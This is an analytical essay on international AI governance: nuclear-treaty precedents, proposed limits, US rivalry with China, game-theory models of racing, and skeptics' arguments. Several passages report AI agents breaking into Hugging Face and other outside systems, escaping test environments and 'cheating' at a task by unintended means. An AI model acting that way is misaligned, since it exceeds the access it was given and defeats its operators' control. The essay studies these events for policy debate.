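The best precedent for treating advanced AI as a shared danger is the pair of nuclear agreements reached in 1963. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following June they agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear of nuclear war was not the only cause. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and the public had worried about fallout since 1954, when an American test sickened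 the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But four years of talks had produced no treaty before the crisis, and one was signed within ten months of it. Both sides kept their arsenals and went on testing underground.

Fear of nuclear weapons was not enough to bring them under international control in 1946. CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* recalls that, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed that the UN control nuclear resources and ensure their peaceful use. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its own program and admit inspectors while the United States kept its bombs until the new system was working. The Soviet Union refused, and it tested a bomb in 1949.

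People were frightened in both 1946 and 1963, so the terms on offer probably explain more of the difference than fear does. In 1963 restraint left the two sides roughly where they had been, while in 1946 it would have left one of them without the decisive weapon. The 1972 ban on biological weapons, which Kritski and Almeida also cite, resembles the 1963 case, since the United States had already given up such weapons in 1969, partly because officials thought they had little military use. If the pattern holds for AI, fear should help most with limits that require little sacrifice from either rival, such as keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions, and least with a halt, which would fix one country's lead in place or take it away.

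Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues suspect in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, March 2026) that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great. They recommend preparing for one with diplomatic back channels, networks of experts and better sharing of information between companies and governments. The Cuban crisis gives some hope to those who want to act before the harm, because it was a near miss. The break-in at Hugging Face may have been one too, and within two months it moved 20 governments, though not the two whose agreement matters most.

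### What the proposals would forbid

People who accept the argument have proposed very different limits. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license frontier developers. The September call and the Paris declaration focus on common testing. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviors to prohibit everywhere. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose terms appear in The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Barnett and Scher want an international halt.

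| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Building or releasing a frontier system without first showing that it is safe and controllable; AI that improves itself | National governments, through licenses, liability and exclusion from their markets |
| Common testing standards | Releasing a frontier model before independent experts have tested it | National authorities, perhaps with an international institution to help with verification |
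| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Whatever governments agree to rule out | Governments, under an agreement they have yet to write |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and has public support | Not specified |
| Halt treaty | Developing or deploying frontier AI anywhere until it can resume without catastrophic risk | Governments together, largely by monitoring and controlling specialized chips |

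A country can start licensing by itself, but by the third premise, a license in one country does nothing about a laboratory in another. Aguirre proposes shutting companies that fail basic safety requirements out of the market, which might work on a company that needs foreign customers but not on a military program. A United States law would directly reach several of the leading developers. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other American groups, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits.

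Testing standards are the least demanding proposal, and they have attracted the most governments. The September call is for companies to adopt "mandatory" testing, but only a law can make testing mandatory, and the call does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a different kind of pressure, Altman's plan for a US-led forum that would give countries and companies access to the technology if they follow its rules. The plan would work only while American models were worth having, and China would be unlikely to accept American leadership.

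The idea of red lines appeals to people with different worries. According to CoinGeek, a trade site, the campaign's examples include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. The campaign doesn't endorse any particular line. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that when Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for red lines in September 2026, he complained that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI. Leaving the list open made signatures easier to collect and left the hard bargaining to governments.

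Barnett and Scher distinguish the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. The ability, which they call an "Off Switch," consists of the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict frontier AI. The decision is a "Halt," which might last for decades. They compare this path with three others and rate the risks of each, including lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with a harmful order such as a permanent global dictatorship.

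| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop frontier AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races for unilateral control of AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little regulation, much as now | High | High | Mid | Mid |
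| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow one another down by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and their preferred path scores best. They seem to have assumed a halt that works when they gave the first row its low scores. They concede that a halt would be difficult to achieve, but the risk columns do not reflect that difficulty. A major power that secretly broke a halt could end up ahead of everyone who had kept to it.

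The Off Switch has wider support than the Halt because it commits nobody to using it. Anthropic said that slowing frontier development would probably be good if it were possible, and pointed to signs that its models were beginning to help build their successors, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A week later, in June 2026, OpenAI wrote that an international organization should make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed." But in the same post OpenAI listed an automated AI researcher among its main goals. Aguirre wants governments to forbid that kind of self-improvement now.

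## The case for treating AI as a contest between states

Many officials in Washington accept that frontier AI can be dangerous but think international limits would make the danger worse. They fear that a hostile government, chiefly China, will get far enough ahead in AI to dictate terms to everyone else. They also expect that less scrupulous governments would break an agreement in secret and take the lead from those that kept it. Someone who holds this view can accept the first four premises of the argument for shared danger and reject only the fifth, that states need to agree on limits.

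### The US government's case

The second Trump administration took this position almost at once. An executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance." In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House's fullest statement of its reasons, describes a race for global dominance and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins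 AI wins," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

The best argument for this position is that nobody could enforce an agreement on a government determined to cheat. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a single data center can train a model for hospitals one month and for a navy the next. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that checking compliance would give rivals extensive access to a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe still propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies adopt standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military systems recognizable, which would be useful but would not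 slow AI development.

The second argument is that AI will decide which countries are strong. Amodei (2025) made this case in the *Wall Street Journal* two weeks before Trump took office. He wrote that AI was probably "the most powerful and strategic technology in history" and expected it to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027. Such systems could do months of skilled work, including designing new weapons. A government that believed this would be reckless to let a rival build them first.

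James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts the military half of this argument. He thinks that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work, is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike, because nobody could test such an attack beforehand and the defender could use decoys, vary its routines and keep key systems off networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion, so losing would be damaging but not fatal. But Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that a government might still attack because it wrongly thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

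Third, the administration distrusts the bodies that would write global rules. The Action Plan objected that too many proposals from the UN, the G7, the G20 and similar groups were burdensome or promoted values at odds with American ones, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. These objections have some merit, since a body open to every state gives governments that censor their citizens a say in rules about speech. The plan still called for American diplomats to argue for better rules inside these organizations. But by that September, when Kratsios addressed the Security Council, the administration was rejecting centralized control outright.

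These officials do acknowledge some catastrophic risks. The White House warned in the same plan that the most powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it told government experts to test for this. It wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It also conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system, and he hoped the UN would play a constructive part.

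A government can consistently acknowledge these risks and reject global governance as long as the danger is misuse, but loss of control is harder to reconcile with that position. Trump has mostly denied that possibility. In September 2026 he said that "very negative forces" were raising fears of "things that won't happen," though he allowed that "we could put guardrails."

The safeguards so far are voluntary. In August 2026, the government began offering security reviews of advanced models before release. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."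 Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), although his summit with Xi Jinping had just produced a channel for reporting AI incidents.

People who see AI as a contest still disagree about how to win it. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate hearing on December 2 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argued that Chinese companies would otherwise learn to do without American technology.

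### Threat and risk in 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both the logic of threat and the logic of risk in American writing about AI. They studied 25 "speech acts," which were reports, orders, statements and articles from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They marked passages with 30 codes, which are labels for themes such as "adversary" or "regulation." They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. "Security" was used most often, 1,367 times, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" was used 575 times, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

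Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted how often two codes occurred together:

| | Militarization | Regulation | Control | Security | Protect | Impact | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 0 | 19 | 41 | 29 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| Adversary | 18 | 1 | 13 | 25 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Threat | 11 | 7 | 14 | 90 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Risk | 27 | 66 | 106 | 145 | 27 | 45 | 40 |
| Danger | 2 | 8 | 14 | 24 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
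| Harm | 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The American writers who discussed catastrophe were mostly writing about control and rules, while those who named an enemy were often writing about armed forces. "Catastrophic" appears with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization," while "adversary" appears with "regulation" once and with "militarization" 18 times.

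Individual documents differ just as sharply. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" accounts for 10.67 percent of all codings and "regulation" for 3.34 percent. The report refers to China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" accounts for 1.60 percent and "regulation" for 20.32 percent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's job explains much of the difference, since a security commission exists to look for threats. Most of the scientists' texts were written on behalf of humanity as a whole, but in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wanted to protect the "free world," chiefly from China. Two of the 25 texts, including a State Department speech, used neither kind of security language.

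The two researchers favor the language of risk because they think it makes lasting cooperation easier. They worry that talk of national threats will encourage states to race or, in the extreme case, to bomb a rival's data centers before it pulls ahead. They don't think rivalry is always harmful, since models that American companies guard against Chinese theft are also harder for terrorists to steal.

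The study covers one country, and its texts stop in 2024, before the speeches and plans of the second Trump administration. Twenty-five texts is a small sample, and because the table uses raw counts, a long government report affects the totals far more than a one-sentence statement. The zero may mean that scientists wrote the texts about catastrophe and defense specialists wrote the ones about armies. The coding depends on the researchers' judgment, and they do not report whether a second person would have labeled the passages the same way. They work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study and has a stake in how people discuss such risks. Their counts are good evidence that the two vocabularies rarely appear together, but can't show that either one changed a policy.

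### How a warning can become a reason to race

A scientist who warns officials that AI could kill everyone is also telling them that AI will be extraordinarily powerful, and some officials will believe only the second part. Many of these warnings compare AI to the atomic bomb. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended building AGI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb.

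A simple game shows why a partial warning may be worse than none. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to A under three beliefs about AI. The numbers are invented, and zero stands for a catastrophe that destroys both states. B's values are the same with the roles swapped.

| What the states do | AI is an ordinary industry | AI decides which state is dominant | AI decides which state is dominant, but any race has a 50% chance of catastrophe |
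|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only A races | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Both race | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Only B races | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If AI is an ordinary industry, the leading state gets 7 points and the lagging state gets 5. When both race, each has an even chance of leading, which is worth 6 points on average, but the expense and tension reduce that to 4. State A would like to race alone, but if state B is already racing, A does better to stay out and get 5 than to race and get 4.

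Now suppose a warning persuades both governments that AI will decide which of them dominates the other. A government that races alone now gets 10, and the other gets 2. A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 10 rather than 6 if B holds back, and 4 rather than 2 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 4, although both could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies as caught in one. Neither side can rely on the other's promise of restraint, since each gains by breaking its own. An agreement would need penalties heavy enough to cancel that gain, which is why the administration's point about enforcement matters so much.

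In the last column, both governments also believe the other half of the warning, that winning is itself dangerous. Any race now has an even chance of ending in catastrophe, which halves every figure except those where both restrain. A now does better to restrain if B restrains (6 rather than 5), but still does better to race if B races (2 rather than 1). Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and argue that superintelligence presents one. Each side wants to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will. Verification becomes much more valuable, since neither side would want to cheat if it could see that the other was restraining.

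On these numbers, racing alone is worse than joint restraint only if the chance of catastrophe is above 40 percent. At 10 percent, a risk that would horrify most people, racing alone is still worth 9, more than joint restraint. The threshold depends heavily on how bad catastrophe is compared with losing to a rival. If catastrophe counts as −50 instead of zero, the threshold falls to about 7 percent. People who disagree about whether to race may therefore disagree partly about whether a world led by their rival, whether Beijing or Washington, would be nearly as bad as catastrophe.

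It also matters whether a second racer adds to the danger. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another paper in the Kreps volume, argues that rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and that this is already visible in the industry. Suppose a race between two states ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when one races alone. Joining B's race is then worth 0.8 to A and staying out is worth 1, so A should hold back even if B races.

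Anthropic has argued nearly the opposite, that a comfortable American lead would make AI safer. It describes two possible futures for 2028. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it leaves them open and Chinese laboratories nearly catch up. The company warned that a close race would erode safety standards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. A country two years ahead would have room to slow down, but it might not do so, because its own companies compete with one another and a rival that is falling behind has more reason to take risks.

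### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, objected to describing AI development as a race. They thought the description could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it creates fear, makes it harder for rivals to talk and favors quick fixes over careful ones. If the description leads to an actual race, developers may skimp on safety and governments may come closer to war. If somebody wins, a very small group may end up with a great deal of power. They suggested describing AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

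Belief in a gap that did not exist helped drive the Cold War arms race. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviets had only a handful of these missiles. The United States built about a thousand anyway, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

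*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one nation's defensive steps look like aggression to another and set off an arms race that neither wanted. Chip controls are a likely example. American officials present them as a precaution, but Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold their country back, which gives them a reason to develop their own chips faster.

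Defenders of the race language reply that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. China announced in 2017 that it meant to be the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. The United States has restricted chip exports since 2022, and both countries' armed forces are buying AI. Defenders argue that a government that stopped using the word "race" would face the same competitor and might be less prepared.

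That reply is convincing about rivalry in general, but the word "race" covers several contests. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but that competition could still tempt armed forces to deploy systems before testing them properly. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to superintelligence, and that American policy based on such a race might bring it about. China can compete hard for customers, chips and military uses without betting on superintelligence, and American officials may start the more dangerous race if they take that competition as proof that it is already under way.

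Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race to AGI would reduce the chance of a war through miscalculation. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess how far their rivals have gotten, and such a race would shorten that period. But an earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), found in a mathematical model that the more teams knew about one another's capabilities, the greater the danger of an AI disaster, since each could judge how much safety to sacrifice in order to win. Kreps mainly addresses war and the model mainly addresses accidents, so both may be right, and governments would have to decide which danger is greater.

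### Both arguments in one call to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, combines the two views. It gives two reasons for slowing AI development, and neither involves a foreign enemy. The first is that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective." Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

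He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want to halt training, but to give companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would accept similar oversight.
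2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei raises the argument about rivals near the start of the essay, where he warned that declining to build AI could simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers" and promised that the United States could pace AI without losing its lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he later asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead would pose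 "grave danger for the US and the world," and that his measures could widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. The newspaper is backed by the Chinese state and chose passages that suited its case, but it also reported his view that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

Each government responded mainly to the part of the essay that threatened it, and each accused the proposal of helping the other side. Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony." A Global Times editorial described it as a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*). Both governments already had reasons to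 object, since Trump opposed limits on AI and China opposed the chip controls. But the essay's passages on China gave Beijing an easy way to dismiss the rest.

Liu Shaoshan, one of three Chinese researchers whom the Global Times consulted, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilization. By this argument, which securitization theorists would recognize, a warning meant to justify restraining a company can also turn it into something the state must protect.

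Critics on both sides of the Pacific also pointed to Anthropic's financial interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept competitors in their current positions would benefit the leader. This is a reason to want someone other than Anthropic to set the pace, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

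Xiang Ligang, another of the Global Times's experts, called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. The two aims are not strictly contradictory, since during the Cold War the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union, and Washington still signed arms control treaties with Moscow. But those treaties left the two sides roughly level, whereas Amodei was asking China to accept limits during the years in which he hoped to widen the American lead. A Chinese official who agreed with him about the importance of those years would have strong reason to refuse.

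He kept both arguments in a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed laws requiring testing, outside evaluators and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls."

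## The case that catastrophic risk is overstated

Skeptics have argued in more detail than Trump, who remarked that people fear "things that won't happen." They say that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the risk, that AI will change the world too slowly to cause a sudden disaster, and that companies profit from warning of catastrophe. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. Someone who thinks the probability estimates are worthless may still fear a catastrophe, and a company can profit from a warning that is true.

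### Whether the probabilities mean anything

People who worry about AI often state their fear as a probability of extinction, or "p(doom)." In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on these numbers. To show how differently people interpret them, they cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They also argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that each fails for AI.

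Most risk estimates are based on past cases. An insurer, for example, prices a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

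A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. For AI, some researchers have assumed that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than anything in asteroid science. It also wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

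That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters," people trained in methods that improve predictions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.25 and 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. Few people changed their minds. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the reasons participants gave were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

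Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any forecaster's track record could reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better under one standard scoring rule. The number is so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. A test aimed at rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If 300 unrelated events each have a 1 percent chance of happening, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one will happen. If a forecaster gives each event a 1 percent chance and none happens, there is good reason to suspect exaggeration. However, passing such a test on earthquakes and coups would not show any skill at predicting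 what AI will do.

The probability assigned to extinction can decide the policy. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.01 percent chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and a 10 percent chance to 800 million. In an invented example, limits on AI would cost the world $8 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
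|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 80,000 | $100 million |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | 30 million | 3 million | $2.6 million |
| 3% (AI experts' median) | 240 million | 24 million | $330,000 |
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million | $100,000 |

American regulators generally consider it worth spending around $10 million to save a life. By that standard, the limits are far too expensive if the risk is 0.01 percent and a bargain if it is 10 percent. They break even at about 0.1 percent, which is below even the superforecasters' median. But the claim that they would remove a tenth of the risk is as much a guess as the risk estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if the loss includes everyone who might ever be born, as some people count it, almost no probability is small enough to ignore.

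Governments plan for catastrophes whose frequency nobody knows. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so there is no rate to calculate. States still spend heavily on deterrence and early warning because the weapons exist, physicists know what they do, and it is easy to imagine how a crisis might lead to their use. This is a good argument that a danger can deserve a policy even when nobody can quantify it. It is a weaker argument for halting AI, because the path from today's models to extinction is much harder to trace than the path from a missile launch to a destroyed city.

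Chin, who takes catastrophic risk seriously, concedes that people mostly describe extinction by AI vaguely and rarely set out the steps that would lead to it. Chin proposes mapping those steps. One pathway starts with a model that can help make a biological weapon, continues with the weapon's release, and ends in mass deaths. Researchers can study and block individual steps even if nobody can estimate the probability of the whole pathway.

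Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. That is also a prediction about something unprecedented, so it is hard to see how they can be confident about it. They put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions because, they argue, a liberal state should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject. But the public never agreed to run the risk, and it would be harmed if the optimists turned out to be wrong.

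A single probability of catastrophe may not show how much the forecaster knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) describes a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six but could be as high as four in six. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants officials to judge the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen separately from the strength of the evidence that it won't.

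In one study that Lohn cites, a "concerned" group put the risk at 25 percent and a group of skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. A forecaster who says 25 percent may be 25 percent certain that a catastrophe will happen and 75 percent certain that it won't. Or the forecaster may be 0.1 percent certain that it will, 0.3 percent certain that it won't, and ignorant about the rest. Both give the same probability because the ratio of evidence for and against is still one to three. An official given the first kind of forecast could start weighing costs and benefits, while one given the second would have more reason to fund research and avoid irreversible steps.

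### Whether AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. Many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it does not mean mundane or predictable.

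Narayanan (2026) presented an updated version of the framework, *What will be left for us to work on?*, at a machine learning conference in Seoul that July. An invention changes the economy only after companies have turned it into products and people have learned to use them, which he expects to take decades for AI. He said the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

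One obstacle is that AI agents are unreliable. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might get the same 70 percent of its tasks right every time, so a hospital could give it only those tasks. Or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, so someone would have to check all its work. Narayanan says that none of the benchmarks his team examined distinguishes these cases. The team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes consistency and the ability to notice one's own mistakes, improved by only five or ten percentage points.

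Narayanan does not think self-improving AI would remove such obstacles all at once. He expects it to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making software faster, while a new medicine would still need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. He therefore expects no single breakthrough that would let one country win everything, and he rejects the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI. If he is right, governments have less reason to race or panic. A speaker in *The AI Trilemma*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly argued that armed forces and governments would have serious difficulty putting the best models to use.

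He does think AI could go badly wrong. He says a future in which AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people would already be catastrophic for democracy and human dignity, whether or not the systems did what their makers wanted. He treats this mainly as a matter of deployment, since people can refuse to give AI systems that control. After the summer's incidents, he returned to the argument on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

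The events of 2026 support this account more as an economic forecast than as a reason for calm. Institutions slow the spread of AI in hospitals and courts, but criminals can use it without a regulator's approval. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software flaws on its own, some in code that was decades old, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. In early May the Trump administration called in the heads of five companies and proposed mandatory vetting of new models, much like drug approval, but by August it was offering only voluntary reviews.

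The ability to attack software soon spread beyond American companies. By November, *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was reporting that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had been able to compromise the Firefox browser. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws first. But a flaw stays dangerous until every hospital and power company has installed the fix, and those are the slow institutions that Narayanan describes.

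The break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence so far about loss of control. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called it the first real-world case of something researchers had long feared. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, though Booth points out that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

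In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that the agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it had basically cheated. Woodward is right that the agent did not rebel, but an AI system that pursues its task for days by means its operators never intended is dangerous even without a rebellion, and warnings about loss of control do not depend on one.

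Anthropic's models had also reached outsiders' systems during tests, so the mistake was not limited to one company. In *Fragments* (2026), the software developer Martin Fowler compares such cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Someone who considers AI a normal technology can reply that laboratories learn to contain viruses, and that better-sealed test environments might have prevented all of these escapes. But both companies failed to contain their models despite having strong reasons to do so.

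The break-in may also slow adoption. *Roundup 87*, from the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that long-running swarms of agents are inherently unstable, and probably more so as the agents get smarter, so companies will keep employing people to supervise them. This is more reassuring about jobs than about safety, because AI companies run such agents in their own laboratories before any bank or hospital does.

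Narayanan's exception for recursive self-improvement may soon become important. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its share offering, that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." If it does, past technologies would be a poorer guide to AI, because they did not speed up their own invention to that degree. It would still be unclear whether faster research produced broader abilities or mostly more efficient software.

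theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a post on a pseudonymous blog, argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything a human can do, but better. That may be the crux for employment, but a model could cause a catastrophe without being able to do everything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly needed to be good at hacking.

### Whether companies gain from the alarm

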